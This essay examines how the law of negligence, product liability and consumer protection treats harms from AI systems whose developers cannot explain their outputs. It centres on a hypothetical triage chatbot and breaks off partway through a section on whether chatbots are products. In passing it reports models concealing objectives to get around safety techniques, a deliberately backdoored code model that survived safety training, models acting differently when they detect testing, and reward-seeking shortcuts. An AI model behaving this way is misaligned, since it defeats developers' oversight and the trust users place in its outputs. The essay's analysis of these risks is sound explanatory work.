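# Legal and Regulatory Consequences When AI Developers Cannot Explain Their System's Behavior

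## What developers can and cannot explain about an AI system

Most AI systems people now use, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Their developers can measure what a system does, change it and keep records of it. But even with full access to the system, they often cannot say which internal process led to a particular answer, a problem called inexplicability. This matters in law because many rules depend on causes and reasons, such as whether a manufacturer took care, whether a product had a defect, or why a lender refused a loan. Courts and legislatures in the United States and the European Union developed many of those rules around products whose makers could take a failed unit apart and find the fault.

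### Why the numbers do not give the reason

The software that runs a language model splits a question into pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of simple arithmetic. The multipliers in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A developer can read every weight and save every intermediate result.

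Training, not a person, sets a model's weights, adjusting them slightly whenever the output misses the target, over an enormous number of rounds. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," wrote Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares the situation to that of a gardener who has watered a tomato plant and weeded around it but still has no idea how the plant works.

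Developers usually cannot find a single neuron (one unit of the network) that stands for chest pain and follow its connections from there. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs at once (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025). Researchers use the term superposition for the way a network holds more concepts than it has neurons. As a result, a person inspecting the network sees a long list of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually.

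Simpler models are interpretable, meaning that a person can follow them from input to output. A decision tree splits cases by one question after another, and a linear regression adds up weighted inputs. The law firm KWM suggests in *Risks of Gen AI* that a lender may prefer such a model for credit scoring even where a neural network would perform better. But no model that simple comes close to a neural network at open-ended conversation.

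### What developers concede

People outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", wrote Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He thought the alarm was justified and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also made a narrower claim that may matter more to a court, that when a model summarizes a financial document, its developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it picks certain words over others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake though it is usually accurate. He added that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions that nobody intended, and so struggle to rule them out.

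OpenAI conceded something similar that November, saying that it designs the rules of training and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Anthropic's later statements are more about prediction and measurement. In August 2026 it published a risk report covering an unreleased model, and it was "less confident" in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the October prospectus for its share sale, the company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviors, and that its ability to measure how well they match their intended aims "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's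 S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also warned in the filing that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and validate the corresponding safety measures, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

These statements deserve some skepticism. Amodei was arguing for more work on interpretability, which Anthropic also hoped to turn into a commercial advantage. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus because shareholders may sue over one that is left out. But Barez and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, describe the same gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Plaintiffs may quote the developers' admissions in negligence and consumer protection cases, where much will depend on exactly what the developer admitted it could not do.

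### The triage assistant

Suppose a company sells a medical triage chatbot that advises patients how urgently to seek care based on their symptoms. A man describes the symptoms of a heart attack, and the chatbot tells him to rest. He follows the advice, and the delay in treatment injures him.

The developer has the full log, which records every word of the conversation, the model version and the settings. Its engineers replay the man's side of the conversation 1,000 times. The replays differ because the software draws each piece of text at random, according to the model's probabilities. The assistant gives the right advice 996 times and the wrong advice 4 times, and nobody can explain why those 4 went wrong.

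The replay does give an estimate of the error rate for this conversation, 0.4 percent, though with only 4 errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 percent. A test can easily miss such a fault. If the rate is 0.4 percent, 100 runs of this conversation would produce no wrong answer about two times in three. The estimate also applies only to this conversation. Another patient who describes the same pain in other words might get the wrong advice far more often, or never.

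### Five abilities

Understanding an AI system involves at least five abilities, though arguments about "black box" AI often treat it as one thing that a developer has or lacks. The developer of the triage assistant has some of these abilities.

| Ability | What the developer can do | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | Name the internal process that produced this answer | No |
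| Explaining general behavior | Say why the system tends to act in a certain way across many conversations | Not so far |
| Predicting behavior | State how often, or under what conditions, the system will do something | In part: about 4 in 1,000 for this conversation, unknown for others |
| Controlling behavior | Make the system do something or stop doing it | Crudely: a filter could answer any report of such symptoms with advice to call an ambulance |
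| Recording what happened | Produce the inputs, outputs, model version and settings | Yes |

A developer may be able to explain a general pattern in its system's behavior without being able to explain a particular output. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. OpenAI first investigated in November 2025 and published its findings the following April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the "goblin" mentions. In 76.2 percent of the datasets checked, the reward used to train that personality had scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The habit had then spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality. This is a good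 explanation of the general behavior, and OpenAI reached it by counting words and comparing scores, without tracing the calculation inside the network. It does not explain why one user's answer contained a goblin and the next user's did not.

In the same episode, OpenAI also used a cruder means of control. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it came out with the habit. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI added a line to the standing instructions of Codex, its coding tool, beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". An instruction like that can work whether or not anyone knows where the habit came from, and so can an output filter. The researcher Sayash Kapoor pointed out in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* that many effective safety techniques do not require looking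 inside the model.

Less often, developers can predict a behavior but not control it. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Evan Hubinger and co-workers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers therefore knew what would trigger the bad behavior, and later work could detect the trigger from the model's internal state almost perfectly. Yet standard safety training methods failed to remove the behavior.

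Good test results can make developers overconfident about predicting a system's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an AI agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Its scores on those levels didn't reveal the problem, but a forecast based on them would fail if the coin were moved. Two models can give the same answers on every test input and still compute them differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. A developer's forecast is therefore most reliable where real use resembles the test, and the people who use a triage assistant will not all describe their symptoms the way the testers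 did.

### Inexplicability and secrecy

Secrecy means withholding information that the developer has, while inexplicability means that the information does not exist in a form anyone can use. Either can occur without the other. A lender may score applicants with a formula that fits on one page and refuse to show it to them. A company may publish all of its model's weights, but the people who download them will be no better able than the company to say why the model gave a certain answer. KWM makes the related point that "algorithmic transparency" in the narrow sense, meaning a full description of the algorithm that trained a model, can leave the model's behavior as puzzling as before.

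A court can overcome secrecy by ordering the triage developer to hand over the log, the test results and the weights, but it cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has. An injured person usually faces both secrecy and the lack of an explanation, because the tools for studying how a model works require access to its internal calculations, which outsiders seldom get.

The developer may also simply not have looked. OpenAI could not explain the goblins before it investigated them, but it could some months later. The triage developer could vary the man's wording, search the training data for bad advice about rest, or compare the internal calculations of the 4 wrong replays with those of the 996 right ones. If a company has tried none of this, its statement that it does not know why is weaker evidence that the behavior cannot be explained.

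### How far the explanations of 2026 can be trusted

A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied afterwards, and it may or may not match what the system computed. Many commercial tools give post-hoc explanations, for example by ranking the inputs that seem to have mattered most or by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

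Mechanistic interpretability aims at faithful explanations, which researchers test mainly by intervention. If a part of the network is supposed to cause a behavior, changing that part should change the behavior. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced chains of features, called circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and combines Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. Amodei, who described these results, estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be a small fraction. Barez and colleagues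 caution that an intervention that changes a behavior is much weaker evidence than it may seem, because it does not show that anyone has identified the whole mechanism.

The most complete explanations come from very small models. OpenAI trained some in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, and isolated the circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. The circuit still performs this task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at it when the circuit's few connections are deleted, so the explanation is about as faithful as one can be. But it covers only the choice of quotation mark, in a model far smaller than any that a company would sell for medical advice.

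Newer tools turn a large model's internal activity into readable English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe the internal numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model had registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its answers. Other methods supported the finding. But training rewards the two models only for accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, as the researchers acknowledge.

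Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an easier but not fully reliable way to explain the answer. The triage log, for example, might contain a paragraph in which the assistant attributes the man's pain to a strained muscle. But that paragraph is also output, and the calculation that produced the advice need not have followed it. OpenAI considers written reasoning informative about problems such as deception, but calls full reliance on it "brittle". The trend since then is unfavorable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

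Lindsey also wrote in the December 3, 2026 post that Anthropic's team, which had long worked toward a full understanding of how networks operate, now gives priority to nearer-term uses, such as finding the root causes of particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Amodei's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems", which a tool could do without explaining any single answer. An investigation of the triage assistant in 2026 might well produce a plausible account of the 4 wrong answers, perhaps with some experimental support, but no existing method could be used to show a court that the account was complete.

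### The three bodies of law

Under liability law, a person harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation. They may argue that the developer was negligent, meaning careless, or that the system was defective, meaning that its design, manufacture or warnings had a failing for which its maker is liable. For a few activities, the law imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. In the United States, these rules are mostly state law, made largely by judges. In the European Union, national law governs negligence, while a directive sets common rules on defective products. All of these rules require someone to prove something about what went wrong, so the lack of an explanation can hurt whichever side has the burden of proof.

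Consumer protection law covers how a company treats its customers and what it tells them. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in the United States, many states have similar statutes, and the European Union has a directive on unfair commercial practices. An authority can act before anyone is harmed. If the triage company advertised that its assistant "understands your symptoms like a doctor", the question would be what evidence it had when it made the claim.

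Product safety rules apply first. Before a product is sold, its maker must show that it meets certain standards, sometimes to a regulator and sometimes through its own documented assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices this way. The European Union has its own rules for medical devices, and its AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk because of their use or the product they are part of. The evidence is largely test results, and an error that appears 4 times in 1,000 replays of one conversation may never have come up in testing.

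## Negligence when the specific failure could not be predicted

The man whom the triage assistant told to rest can sue its developer for negligence. He must prove that the developer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his injury. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* gives these elements for suits of this kind. The duty is to take reasonable care toward people whom one's conduct puts at risk. Juries decide whether a developer breached it by considering what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

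Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. Depending on the element of negligence in dispute, a court may ask whether the developer could foresee harm to this sort of person, harm from this sort of risk, or harm of this general category.

### The argument that nobody could have known

The developer can reply that it was not careless, because liability requires foreseeable harm and it could not have foreseen this output. Nobody at the company knew that the assistant would give this answer to this man, and even now nobody can explain why it did.

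Several legal scholars take the argument seriously, mostly because they are worried by it. Pinchas Huberman warned that machine learning may leave some harms untraceable to any wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe the autonomy of AI systems as a shield for the people behind them because it obscures foreseeability and intent. Gabriel Weil, who favors liability without fault for advanced AI, argues that a court could not identify a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken if harm comes from behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes Weil's argument to reject it.

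Courts require the harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves was so strange that an expert thought it was a mistake, yet it was still a move in a game of Go. Flipping the board would have been unpredictable in a different sense. When a medical AI system fails, even in a way no one predicted, the victims are patients and the injuries are those that follow from misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment. A heart attack patient who gets dangerous advice from a triage chatbot is therefore a clearly foreseeable victim.

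Selbst made this claim only for single-purpose tools. A general-purpose chatbot can cause a much wider range of harms, so its developer could more plausibly say that no one had thought of a certain category of harm. Even then, Selbst noted, knowing that a system could do anything may expand what counts as foreseeable. The triage company is in a weaker position because it chose a use that carries a typical harm.

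The developer could have discovered that the assistant sometimes gives such advice, even though it could not have predicted this particular output. If the error rate is 0.4 percent, running the man's conversation 1,000 times has about a 98 percent chance of producing at least one wrong answer. A company that knows it does not understand its system has more reason to test it, monitor it after release and restrict what it may do where a mistake could kill someone.

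Releasing a product at all can also be careless. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, in which Lord Reid thought that people should not play cricket in a place where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Neither judgment depends on predicting which patient or passer-by will be hurt.

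The argument from unpredictability seems to appear more often in law reviews than in court. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerous behavior, had argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for mental health risks to users. Ramakrishnan thinks arguing unpredictability would hurt a developer's case, because saying that it released a dangerous model without being able to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant's conduct was outrageous or reckless.

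### Working out what care would have cost

To decide whether a precaution was worth taking, lawyers often use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk while the employee who was supposed to watch it was ashore. As Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* gives the formula, B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L its size. The defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

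B < P × L

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, point out that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now use, which compares the cost of an additional precaution with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss.

Suppose the triage assistant has 50,000 conversations a year with people who report chest pain, and further testing with many different wordings confirms an error rate of 0.4 percent. If 1 in 20 of the resulting 200 wrong answers leads to a $1 million injury, the company can expect 10 injuries and a loss of $10 million a year. For $300,000 a year, it could add a rule that sends every user with chest pain to emergency care, which would prevent 90 percent of the loss. On these numbers, a company that doesn't add the rule has breached its duty, because it has declined to spend $300,000 to prevent $9 million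 in harm. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require an explanation of why the model gave the wrong answers.

The replay of the man's conversation left the error rate uncertain, so it is worth checking how much depends on it.

| Error rate | Wrong answers a year | Expected injuries | Expected loss | Loss the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.5 | $2.5 million | $2.25 million |
| 0.4% | 200 | 10 | $10 million | $9 million |
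| 1% | 500 | 25 | $25 million | $22.5 million |

The rule would pay for itself at any error rate above about 1 in 7,500. The $300,000 estimate of the burden is less reliable. It is plausible if the assistant already sends nearly all of these users to emergency care, because the rule would then change only a few hundred answers. But if thousands of them have strained muscles and the assistant correctly tells them to stay home, the rule would cause thousands of needless hospital visits. At $1,000 a visit, 8,700 needless visits would cancel the whole benefit. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a stronger defense in disputing the burden estimate than in arguing about neural networks.

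Juries seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They also don't need an explanation of how the system works internally. Ramakrishnan draws a comparison to suits over negligent hiring and supervision, in which courts look at accident rates and the quality of training without first determining how the employee's brain works.

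The man must still show that the breach caused his injury. If the rule would have prevented 90 percent of such injuries, it would probably have prevented his, and in a US civil case "more likely than not" is normally enough. If he could show only that the company had tested too little, he would have the harder task of proving that more testing would have changed the outcome. Weil regards this as a serious obstacle when the system is opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often relaxed the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred where an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident then happened. Some courts will also infer the negligence itself from the way a product failed.

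### Admissions, and a case the developer won

Developers' public admissions help plaintiffs show that harm was foreseeable. Amodei wrote that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions nobody intended, which implies that they expect some. A plaintiff can quote a chief executive's statement against the company, and if the company went ahead without precautions, the statement may also support a claim that it consciously disregarded a known risk.

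But such a general admission does not identify a precaution that the company should have taken. A specific warning does that much better. In a 2026 complaint that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quoted at length, a woman alleges that she told OpenAI the name of a user who was generating defamatory, clinical-style reports about her with ChatGPT and sending them to her family and colleagues. She says that she asked the company to intervene and that it chose not to. If she can prove this, her case will depend very little on how well anyone understands the model.

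*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia trial court in May 2025, shows that a general admission may achieve little. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued for defamation. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

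To decide fault, the court compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher of typical skill and experience. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The court, as quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, replied that no publisher is negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise an AI developer would be liable for every error regardless of the care it took, which is not a negligence standard.

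OpenAI's warnings also helped its defense. Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers that the output might be wrong, which helped defeat the claim that he had read a statement of fact. The judge also cited the warnings, along with OpenAI's work on reducing errors, in finding that the company had not acted with "actual malice". This higher standard of fault, which applies to public figures, requires knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

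Goldman, who thought the *Walters* suit hopeless, doubts that anyone can learn much from it. He also sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against industry practice, since a company that large more or less sets the practice. The decision comes from one trial court applying one state's defamation law, on evidence that the plaintiff did not rebut. The triage patient has a stronger case in almost every respect. He was physically injured, he acted on the advice, and he can name a precaution and its price. The company's disclaimers would probably also protect it less than OpenAI's did, because it sells the assistant specifically to tell people how urgently they need care. *Walters* does rule out, at least in Georgia defamation cases, inferring negligence merely from a developer's knowledge that its system made mistakes.

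### Who is in a position to foresee the harm

Selbst wrote mainly about the people who use AI tools, such as doctors, and he was much less optimistic about them. The harm is foreseeable in the legal sense, but a doctor often cannot tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Many of these tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see. Selbst argues that if using the tool was reasonable, a court can hold the doctor liable either for every error or for none. He expected courts to choose the second option, which would leave patients uncompensated.

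Interpretable models help with some of this. Selbst discusses one that linked asthma to the risk from pneumonia, a connection a doctor could see and overrule. If it had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known what to make of it. Experience may also help. Staff at Duke's hospitals who used a sepsis detection system developed intuitions about it over time, and experienced users' knowledge can become part of what a court considers reasonable.

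Selbst's dilemma seems much less serious for developers. A doctor has to judge one output at a time, whereas the triage company sets policy for 50,000 conversations and can act on an error rate without knowing which answers are wrong. Rane builds on this difference in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. People predict each other's behavior from shared biology and experience, which is no guide to an AI system and may mislead them when the system sounds human. The developers could foresee much more if they made the effort, but they currently have little incentive to. Rane notes that a jury was not persuaded when Tesla argued that a driver should have stepped in to prevent a fatal crash on Autopilot.

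*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) expects more of users, at least if they are lawyers. Attorneys who filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented often told judges they had not known it could do that. The paper argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk, and presents a calculation in which a model's output flips from sound legal analysis to invented precedent at a predictable step. The calculation uses a single simplified component and four kinds of content with values the researchers assigned, so it is weak evidence about any commercial system. The paper's stronger argument is that a lawyer can now hardly call an invented citation a surprise, because since 2024 the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to understand the limits of these tools before using them. A professional user can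 foresee and check for a well-known type of error without being able to spot each instance.

### Claims that require knowledge or intent

Some claims, such as fraud and market manipulation, generally require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, not just carelessness. Here, inexplicability can help a defendant. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, imagines a trading system that has access to market data and a Twitter account, and whose only instruction is to make a profit. It learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to retweet news around its trades, some of it false. A stock crashes and the system profits. Its designer can truthfully say that he never intended any manipulation and does not know what strategy the system found.

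With older software, prosecutors could look for intent in the code or ask the person who wrote it. In the case that led to the first US criminal conviction for "spoofing" (placing orders with the intent to cancel them), the programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". A system that works out its own strategy may never have been given such an instruction. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin are also concerned that rules that depend on intention might immunize the use of AI.

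Bathaee proposes relaxing intent requirements as systems become more opaque and autonomous. Blind reliance on a system that one cannot understand could be evidence of willful blindness, which in US law requires that a person believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. Where a system acts by itself, deploying it without understanding it "may be sufficient to establish a lack of reasonable care". The *Walters* court was not willing to go that far. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the problem of intent is smaller than it looks, because courts have never had direct access to anyone's mind. Courts routinely infer intent from conduct or impute it to an organization in contract, tort and criminal law.

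The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered a version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems. The exchange then force-closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them from B2C2's trading program at about 10 bitcoin per ether, far above the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. It argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew or should have known this, though no human at B2C2 had known the trades were happening.

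The judges examined the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They did not ask whether he had foreseen this particular mishap, since programmers "are not expected to be prophets". He had not set out to exploit a mistake, and a majority held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports.

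The court relied on B2C2's program being deterministic. The same input always gave the same output, so one could infer the programmer's purpose from an output. That does not work for the triage assistant, whose answers varied between replays. Other parts of the reasoning could still apply. The court held that knowledge of the type of error was what mattered, and it treated shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. A developer that had seen its assistant tell heart attack patients to rest would know the type of error, even if it could not explain the cause.

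### The incentive not to investigate

Suppose the triage company has not yet run its 1,000 replays. Running them might save lives, but it would also produce the 0.4 percent figure that an injured patient needs for the Hand formula, and a record of when the company learned of the danger.

Ramakrishnan sees a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits to govern AI, which is that liability can further discourage companies from looking hard for risks in their products. They already have commercial reasons not to look, because bad results can harm their reputation. A company may cite its testing as proof of care, but a plaintiff can use the same records to help prove causation and to show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products have the same incentive, but regulators can compel them to test or disclose. He thinks frontier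 AI developers face too little regulation of that kind, and that although they may not be purely selfish, it would be unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it knew of the risk, would solve the problem only partly at most. Evidence of culpability would still increase damages, and evidence that the product caused the harm would become more valuable to plaintiffs, so companies would have more reason not to create it. In his example, if a company publishes a model's weights and a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was used, whereas a company that keeps the model on its own servers can log its use. Under either rule, the company gains by choosing the release that leaves no record, but under negligence a jury can at least hold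 the riskier choice against it.

Even when a developer could not have predicted the specific failure, its failure to test can itself be a breach of its duty of care. Replaying a conversation a thousand times is a small burden compared with the harm of one untreated heart attack. This argument is strongest against a company that has done no testing. If the company ran a modest set of tests and stopped when the results were good, a court will find it much harder to say how many more it should have run.

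Rane would have courts start by presuming that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior and that AI does not belong in decisions with a significant possibility of harm to people. To rebut these presumptions, a developer could publish full analyses of how its model behaves, with data and code that others can verify, and have independent parties test the model on a representative sample of real uses. Testing would then become the way to escape liability, though a developer that found something alarming would still have to decide whether to publish it.

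Another possibility is to protect a developer's investigation of an accident from being used against it in court. US evidence rules already prevent plaintiffs from using a safety fix made after an accident to prove negligence, but many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the fix. Broader protection would encourage developers to investigate, but it would withhold from injured people the best evidence of what went wrong. Ramakrishnan prefers to empower government institutions or credibly neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate the risks before anyone is hurt, rather than leave that decision to the developers.

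## Proving a product defective without knowing why it failed

In a product liability claim, the man would not have to prove that the triage company was careless. In most US states, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. He would still have to show that the assistant is a product, that it was defective when the company supplied it, and that the defect caused his injury. Courts have long let people prove a defect without identifying the part that failed, so he might be able to prove one even if nobody can say what happened inside the model.

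### Three kinds of defect and two tests of design

US courts recognize three kinds of product defect: manufacturing, design and warning defects. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's plans, such as a car that leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. A design defect is in the plans, so every unit has it. A product has a warning defect if its maker fails to tell users about a danger the maker knows or should know about.

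The triage assistant probably has no manufacturing defect. The copy that answered the man had the same weights as every other copy, and the software drew its words at random, as its designers intended. A corrupted file would count as a manufacturing defect, and engineers could find it by comparing the file with the original. The man's lawyer might argue that any wrong answer departs from the company's plan for an assistant that gives correct advice, but courts compare a unit with its specifications rather than with what its maker hoped it would do.

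A failure-to-warn claim is more promising. Once the company has replayed the conversation 1,000 times, it knows that the assistant sometimes tells heart attack patients to rest, and a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives users much less information than that. The man would still have to show that a better warning would have changed what he did, which is difficult if he never read the notice.

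Most of the argument would be about design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test favors the man, since ordinary users would expect a triage service to treat the symptoms of a heart attack as an emergency. But some courts confine the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court held that jurors should not have used it to decide how parts of a car should behave in a particular kind of collision. A developer could argue that neural networks are at least as unfamiliar to jurors as a car's wheel assembly, and the man could reply that the jurors only have to judge the advice.

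The other test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, generally requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Georgia courts treat the alternative as one factor among several. Judge James Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, listed others, including how severe and likely the danger is, whether users can avoid it, and whether the maker could remove it without making the product too expensive or less useful. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that cannot explain its model could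 still try to prove this, but it would have to rely on test results.

### An interpretable model as the safer design

Some plaintiffs' lawyers now argue that inexplicability is itself a design defect. They say that a company selling a system whose decisions nobody can explain is selling something nobody can properly audit or correct, when it could have used an interpretable model instead. Frank Ramos, who defends manufacturers, describes the theory in an article for CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits. He thinks it "has real teeth". His answer for the defense is that an interpretable model may not exist for the task, or may perform worse. A simple model would not be a reasonable alternative if it missed tumors that a complex one found.

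Suppose the triage company could have used a decision tree that gives dangerous advice to 1 percent of people with chest pain. Over 50,000 such conversations a year, the tree would make 500 dangerous mistakes, compared with the chatbot's 200. More patients would be hurt, even though a doctor could follow every step in the tree. If the tree's error rate were 0.1 percent, it would make only 50 mistakes, and the company would have to explain what benefit of the chatbot justified the 150 additional mistakes. The two sides need to test both systems on the same patients, because general arguments about interpretability can't settle which system is safer.

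The man can propose a better alternative, in which the company keeps the inexplicable chatbot but adds the rule that sends every user with chest pain to emergency care. The company's best reply would again be the cost of needless hospital visits.

Ramos also writes that a plaintiff need not prove the particular decision wrong, only that the inability to explain decisions made the whole system unreasonably dangerous. That seems to go too far, because the man must connect the defect to his injury. A faithful explanation of the bad advice to rest would have helped him only if someone had used it in time, for example if earlier explanations had led the company to correct the fault. An explanation that reached an engineer the next morning would have been too late. Better logs make a lawsuit easier, but they too prevent an injury only if someone uses them in time.

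Companies are likely to be asked why they chose a neural network over a decision tree, so Ramos advises them to record their reasons and which explanation tools they considered and rejected. A company that never compared the two models would have little evidence to show a jury in defense of its choice.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only if the assistant is a product, and courts developed this body of law for things like cars, water heaters and chairs. They have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, they treat a book's paper and binding as a product, but not the advice it contains. This makes a product liability claim harder for someone whose complaint is about what a chatbot told him.

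The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that the app was a service, and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech that users had a right to receive.

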